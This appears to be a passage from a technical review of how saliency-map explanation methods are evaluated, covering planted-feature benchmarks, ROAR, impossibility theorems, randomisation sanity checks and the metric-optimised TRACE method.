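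People did no better with the maps. In the 2020 study, 54 participants acted as quality testers and rated from 1 to 5 how willing they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for sale. With Integrated Gradients maps, the median rating was 3 for both the sound network and the one that relied on the background. The 2022 study had 200 participants and told only some of them about possible misleading cues. With SmoothGrad maps, both groups gave the defective network a median rating of 3. Only TCAV, which measures a network's sensitivity to a concept the user names, led participants to reject the defective network, and only if they knew about the cues.

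### How the winners compare with ROAR's

| Test | Best method | Best method's result in the 2019 ROAR study | SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad in this test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR (2019) | SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad | – | Best |
| Scrambled labels | SHAP | Absent | Absent |
| BackX, locating the trigger | SmoothGrad, adversarial gradient integration | SmoothGrad on gradients lost to random; the other was absent | Absent |
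| FunnyBirds | Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM or relevance propagation, depending on the network | Integrated Gradients lost to random; the others were absent | Absent |
| Planted background, even key | Integrated Gradients | Lost to random | Last |
| Planted background, weighted key | VarGrad | Best or nearly best | First and second |
| Hospital tag in use | Guided Backprop | Lost to random, except with few pixels removed | Absent |

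Apart from VarGrad, every winner in these tests that the ROAR study also included had lost to a random ranking there. Their wins are evidence against reading the ROAR result as "these methods find nothing", which the sign of the scores had already made doubtful. They are little evidence on whether SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad deserved to win in ROAR, because only one of the planted-answer studies included those two methods, and its two answer keys gave opposite results. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) agrees with ROAR. In its own tests, which check whether a map follows a known trend in the data or model, Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad-Squared beat plain Integrated Gradients on a network with a known misleading cue.

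The planted-answer tests also disagree with one another. Grad-CAM was among the best methods on one FunnyBirds network and among the worst in BackX. The shape of the planted feature may explain this, since a coarse map like Grad-CAM's can cover a compact beak more easily than it can trace the fine lines of a watermark.

### Are planted features too easy?

A planted feature usually stands out more than a natural one. *Feature salience* (2026) warns that this can inflate scores, because a method that marks whatever stands out will mark the planted feature too. Its examples include artificial lesions inserted into medical images. It recommends planting features that match the statistics of the surrounding image, so that they blend in.

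The evidence is mixed on whether saliency methods find more visible cues more easily. Zhou and colleagues varied the visibility of their alterations, for instance by changing the watermark's font size from 7 to 15 pixels, and only SHAP on watermarks consistently did better as the cue became more visible. Yang and colleagues also found that a more visible trigger was no easier to locate. But the saliency methods in the 2022 study found tags and stripes and missed the blur. The kind of cue may matter more than its strength.

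*AttributionLab* (2023) concedes that its synthetic settings look primitive but defends them as a controlled laboratory for examining methods before people deploy them. Hesse and colleagues tried real backgrounds and textured body parts, found that the networks learned to ignore them, and went back to the simpler pictures because the results hardly changed. They still recommend testing on natural images as well. If a method misses the only useful feature in a simple picture, there is no reason to trust it on a harder one. The case for using these tests to rank methods is weaker, because the order of the methods changed between networks even when the birds stayed the same.

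Tests that use no pictures or training still involve choices. *XAI-Units* (2025) provides models whose correct scores follow from their formulas, like the two-input function at the start. But it calculates those scores relative to a baseline, so a different baseline can change the correct scores, and methods that use the same baseline have an advantage. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) defines importance by intervening on the input, which also requires choosing what to change a feature to. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which tests methods on tables of artificial data, found that no method was best in every setting. It suggests that automated machine learning tools should let users choose the saliency method and show them how accurate each one was, instead of fixing one by convention.

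Zhou and colleagues propose a more modest use of planted answers that partly addresses the question of transfer. Before explaining a real network, a developer trains another one that must rely on a known feature and tests the planned saliency method on it. A team working on chest scans could scramble the labels, add a small timestamp to the images in one class, and check whether the saliency maps highlight it. Because the test uses the team's own images and network design, it is closer to the real task than a public benchmark. If the method passes, the team still learns only that it can find the kind of cue they planted.

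## Could any single score rank all methods, even in principle?

Each test so far has had its own faults, which a better-designed test might avoid. Two theoretical papers from 2022 suggest that part of the disagreement would remain even then. Saliency methods describe different aspects of a model, and a map can describe one aspect well and another badly.

### Every explanation fits somewhere and fails somewhere else

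Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, treat an explanation as a simple model, usually a linear one, that imitates the network near one input. Building it means deciding how to vary the input and how to measure the mismatch between the simple model and the network. They prove that eight common methods do this and differ only in those two choices. Six of them are:

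| Method | How it varies the input | What it tries to match |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Adds vanishingly small noise | The network's slope |
| SmoothGrad | Adds noise of a chosen size | The network's slope |
| Integrated Gradients | Scales the whole input by a random factor from 0 to 1 | The network's slope |
| Occlusion | Switches features on or off one at a time | The network's output |
| LIME, KernelSHAP | Switch random sets of features off | The network's output |

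Guided Backprop, Grad-CAM, FullGrad and DeepLIFT don't fit the scheme.

Suppose the saturating function from the first example, f(x) = min(x, 1), takes inputs from 0 to 2, and the input to explain is x = 2. The gradient there gives a flat line at height 1, which is exact for inputs from 1 to 2 but wrong by 1 at x = 0. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives a line of slope 0.5, which is exact at 0 and 2 but wrong by 0.5 at x = 1. Any straight line has a worst error of at least 0.25 over the whole range.

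Han and colleagues call this smallest possible worst error d. They prove a "no free lunch" theorem that however well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its error is at least d. The theorem assumes that the error measure is zero only where the two models agree. If the simple model can copy the network exactly, d is zero and the theorem is trivial. The proof follows from the definition of d, since every simple model has a point where its error is at least d, and so its error is at least d on any neighbourhood containing that point.

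Strictly, this proves only that every explanation is bad somewhere. No explanation is the least bad everywhere either, because at the point where the chosen line misses the network's output, some other line passes exactly through it.

Han and colleagues then checked whether the effect appears in ordinary tests. They explained the predictions of networks trained on two tabular datasets, one of life expectancy by country and one of home loans, and altered the features ranked highest or lowest. When they replaced the features with zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added random noise, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. The pattern held across both datasets, several models, and both the highest- and lowest-ranked features.

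The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, because a linear explanation can reproduce them, but the reversal that Picard and colleagues proved does. For f = 2x₁ + x₂ at the point (1, 3), the gradient is (2, 1), while Integrated Gradients from zero gives (2, 3). The two tests rank different maps higher, although anyone who knows the input can reconstruct the model from either map.

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows the same alignment on handwritten digits. When the test filled deleted pixels with zeros, it favoured explanations that also used zeros. When it handled deletions with a second model, trained to cope with missing pixels, it favoured explanations built on that model. But explanations based on the Shapley value, which SHAP also uses, scored best in both cases. So changing how the test removes features can reverse some comparisons and leave others the same.

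### The same score for opposite behaviour

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in *PNAS* in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion about a narrower group of methods. These methods must be complete, meaning that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. They must also be linear, meaning that if the model is a sum of separate one-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

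Suppose that a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls when one feature increases slightly. The user sees the feature's score and applies some rule, such as reading a positive score as "rises". Specificity is the chance that the rule is right about the rising model it handles worst, and sensitivity is the same for falling models. The theorem is that for any rule based on a complete and linear method,

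specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin flip already scores 0.5 on each side. The same limit applies to any two local behaviours the user might want to distinguish.

The theorem assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes the user is asking about, as a black image normally does. It also assumes that the family of possible models is rich enough to join any local behaviour to a simple piecewise linear function elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

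One feature is enough to show why. Take the input x = 1 and a baseline of 0. Completeness then fixes the score at f(1) − f(0), whatever happens in between:

| How the output moves as x goes from 0 to 1 | Score | Gradient at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Climbs steadily from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Climbs from 0 to 1.5 at the halfway point, then falls to 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Climbs from 0 to 1 at the halfway point, then stays flat | 1 | 0 |
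| Falls from 1 to 0.5 at the halfway point, then climbs back to 1 | 0 | 1 |

When a feature scores 1, the output may be about to rise, fall or stay the same, and a score of 0 doesn't mean that the feature has no effect. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features. The gradient gets all four cases right, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it reliably detects whether a model responds to small enough changes.

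One objection is that the theorem requires success on every model in the family, including contrived ones that training would never produce. In one of two replies, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a simple family of curves with one random coefficient, the sign of the score disagrees with the slope between 25% and 50% of the time, which is poor but still better than chance.

The other reply is an experiment on ten networks trained on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. It moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and tested how well each method could tell whether raising the feature would help more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method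 was close to guessing.

So the problem isn't limited to contrived models. But both questions are about small changes, which suits methods that look only at small changes. The image result may also partly reflect the small effects being measured, since changing one pixel by a tenth of its range hardly affects most networks.

The theorem covers only complete and linear methods, and it limits what a user can infer from one feature's score. It doesn't address whether two methods agree. Some later summaries overstate it, including Sarpong and Commey's, which cites it as showing that disagreement among methods is "mathematically unavoidable".

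A user who knows more about the model can also infer more. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) shows that if the model could be any polynomial, even the exact output and gradient at one point don't restrict its predictions elsewhere, because whatever the labels at other points are, some polynomial fits them and has the same output and gradient at the original point. If the gradient's rate of change is limited, the explanation becomes informative. Suppose the slope is 1 and can change by at most 2 per unit. Then increasing the input by 0.1 must raise the output by between 0.09 and 0.11.

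Redundant features produce a separate impossibility. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete (ordering every pair of features) at once. The proof, which the Lean proof checker verifies, assumes only that equally good models can rank the features differently. In the earlier three-pixel data, f = x₁ and f = x₂ are both perfect models, but a faithful ranking puts x₁ above x₂ for the first and below it for the second. A stable ranking would be the same for both models, so it must be wrong about one of them or leave the pair unordered.

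### Scrambling the network

Even without a score that ranks every method, a minimum requirement could rule some out. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, proposed that a map of a trained network should differ from a map of the same network with random weights. A map that stays the same without the learned weights can't help someone debug the network. Their workshop paper reported that many maps hardly changed when the weights were randomized.

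Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, their reply to the workshop paper, traced the result for Integrated Gradients to two choices. Adebayo and colleagues had ignored the signs of the scores and had included the black pixels that fill nearly 80% of a typical handwritten digit image. Integrated Gradients always gives those pixels a score of zero when the baseline is black, so any two maps agree on them. Sundararajan and Taly found that two unrelated lists of positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if they have zeros in the same half of their places.

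Without the black pixels, the correlation between the maps of the trained and scrambled networks fell to about 0.4. Multiplying the image by random numbers gives about the same value, so the remaining agreement didn't come from the trained network. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero. Sundararajan and Taly noted that these results don't show that the maps are trustworthy.

The expanded paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reports results with and without signs. It has two checks:

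1. Replace the network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compare the map at each stage with the original.
2. Shuffle the training labels, train a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them, and compare its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the randomization test. Guided Backprop and its combination with Grad-CAM failed, because their maps stayed almost the same no matter how many layers were randomized. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. Their signed correlation with the original map dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, yet the outline of a bird remained visible. Both methods multiply by the input, so the input's shapes appear in the map even when the gradient is noise. Adebayo and colleagues worry that an analyst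 could mistake a map from a network trained on random labels for a real explanation. Sundararajan and Taly also accept that people look at the picture and not at the numbers.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images distorted the sanity-check results. If an image contains one centred digit, a random network may respond to the digit because nothing else is there, so its map can resemble the correct one. They designed tasks that avoid this problem. In one, the network had to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, only one of two side-by-side photographs determined the label. On these tasks, Guided Backprop's maps differed clearly between trained and random networks, and they marked the right object.

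Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the checks may be too weak to separate the existing methods. Their results, which they judged by looking at example maps, show that Guided Backprop's maps do depend on the network. The method still isn't safe on ordinary pictures, as its false alarms in the hospital-tag experiments showed.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the amount of change as a score. They prove that a map of pure noise gets a nearly ideal result on structural similarity, one of the measures in the checks, because two noise maps are unrelated. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why the gradient does well.

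They also argue that a faithful map shouldn't change completely when the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to a smooth lake surface, random layers above them can't respond to it either, so the lake should be dark in the map both before and after randomisation. Strongly active parts of the lower layers also tend to stay influential. By their formula, if one group of neurons is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, random weights give the weaker group the larger combined effect at most about 3% of the time. In a ResNet, connections that skip over the randomised layer preserve much of the original output, and the map should show that.

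Binder and colleagues conclude that the checks can show whether a method depends on the network, but can't rank the methods that pass. They support this with a deletion test on three ImageNet networks, in which Guided Backprop and versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat the gradient and Integrated Gradients. That evidence is weaker than their theory, because deletion tests are imperfect, as the team acknowledges, and several of its members helped invent relevance propagation.

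*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) keeps the basic idea but proposes two fixes. One averages maps over noisy copies of the input to reduce the influence of noise. The other, instead of comparing maps, measures how much more complex a map becomes after the whole network is randomized.

Researchers now treat randomisation checks more as a diagnostic than as grounds for rejecting a method. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) introduces a method, SplitLRP, whose maps before and after randomising a network's last three layers had a rank correlation of about 1.00. The paper reports this result and cites the criticisms of the check. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) randomised all the weights of an Earth-system model at once and found that Integrated Gradients did fairly well, contrary to its earlier reputation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparison with a random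 network as a statistical test for any interpretability finding, but calls it "a low bar".

### Building a map to win the deletion test

A deletion score can help compare methods designed for other purposes. If a method is designed to maximise the score, a high score mainly shows that the optimisation worked. *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations* (Wang and Wang, 2024) presents TRACE, a method designed to push the score as far as possible.

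The deletion test uses only the order in which a map ranks the patches of an image, so finding the best map means finding the best order. A 7-by-7 grid of patches has 49 factorial possible orders, far too many to try. Wang and Wang prove that the problem is NP-hard and use a method called TRACE to search for a good order instead. TRACE repeatedly swaps two random patches and keeps the swap if the score improves. Early on, it sometimes keeps a worse order to avoid getting stuck. After 5,000 steps, it turns the order into a heatmap. With only 16 patches, Wang and Wang could calculate a limit that no order can beat, and TRACE came very close to it.

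They compared TRACE with eight existing methods. The score here is the gap between the curves for deleting the least important and the most important patches first, with zeros as the replacement value, and higher is better:

| Network | Integrated Gradients | Best of the eight existing methods | TRACE, tuned on raw class scores | TRACE, tuned on probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10.28 | 16.24 (Grad-CAM) | 24.98 | 31.69 |
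| VGG-16 | 13.71 | 18.77 (Information Bottleneck Attribution) | 25.80 | 31.25 |
| MobileNetV3 | 8.49 | 16.78 (Grad-CAM) | 27.55 | 33.86 |
| DenseNet-161 | 12.20 | 19.82 (Grad-CAM) | 28.00 | 35.25 |

TRACE scores far above every existing method. Its two versions differ by five to seven points because the test in the table tracks probabilities and only one version was tuned on them. The best map therefore depends on the form of the test.

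A method that scores 16 instead of 10 is closer to what the search would find. That is evidence of faithfulness only if the search finds what the user wants to know, which it sometimes doesn't. When Wang and Wang tuned TRACE only on deleting the most important patches first, with small patches, the heatmaps looked like noise. The prediction also dropped quickly when the patches ranked least important were deleted first. The search had found places where damage confuses the network, whether or not they held evidence for the class. Wang and Wang recommend using larger patches and either deleting the least important ones first or using the difference between the two orders.

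The TRACE paper presents TRACE as an explanation in its own right, since masking the patches it marks does change the prediction. But the paper also states that any test has some method that maximises it, and ends with a question about that method: "is that the desired explanation?"

Milder versions of the problem are common. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) produces its maps with a "deletion game" and then evaluates them with the deletion score. In *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), a finer grid improved the method's deletion score from 0.097 to 0.090 (lower is better) but worsened its insertion score from about 0.40 to 0.34. The paper gives reasons for preferring the deletion test, but its own method leads on that test, so readers can't easily separate the reasons from the result.

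### Which disagreements do the theorems explain?

The theorems best explain ranking reversals that occur when the way of removing information changes. Han and colleagues' own experiment is the clearest example, and Picard and colleagues' results with different replacement values also fit this explanation.

The theorems don't explain every disagreement. Han and colleagues' theorem concerns one model at one input, so it doesn't predict Duan and colleagues' finding that rankings on the same test rarely carried over between networks, though it is compatible with it. Mask leakage and the advantage of blurred maps come from the tests, and some scores are noisy. The theorems also don't explain why SmoothGrad-Squared beat SmoothGrad by more than 50 points under ROAR.

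The theorems also show that reversals are possible, but not that they are common. In Wang and Wang's results for ResNet-18 and DenseNet-161, the eight existing methods rank in exactly the same order whether zeros, the average colour or a blur replaces the deleted patches. All three replacements overwrite whole patches, so they test the network in similar ways, and large patches cause less distortion than pixel-by-pixel deletion. The order does change on AlexNet, an older and less accurate network.

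### Settling the question before the score

A score can still be valid for one stated question, and most of the critics say so. Han and colleagues write that once someone has chosen the neighbourhood, the best explanation is the one fitted to it. Yona and Greenfeld suggest asking which method is better for a given task. Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the task concretely before choosing a method, then addressing it as directly as possible.

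Some tasks can be answered directly with little computation. Suppose we want to know whether a model's output changes by more than 1% when one feature moves by up to 5%, and the output can't change faster than the feature does. Testing random values in that range never gives a false positive, and by Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, five tests detect a sensitive model at least 92% of the time. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features, and they estimate about 20,000 for ten features together, such as the pixels of a small watermark.

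Saliency methods are still useful where direct testing would take too long. A developer could run the direct test on a few small cases, score several saliency methods by how well they match it, and use the best one on the rest. That score would rank any set of methods, including ones tuned to it, but only for the question the direct test answers.
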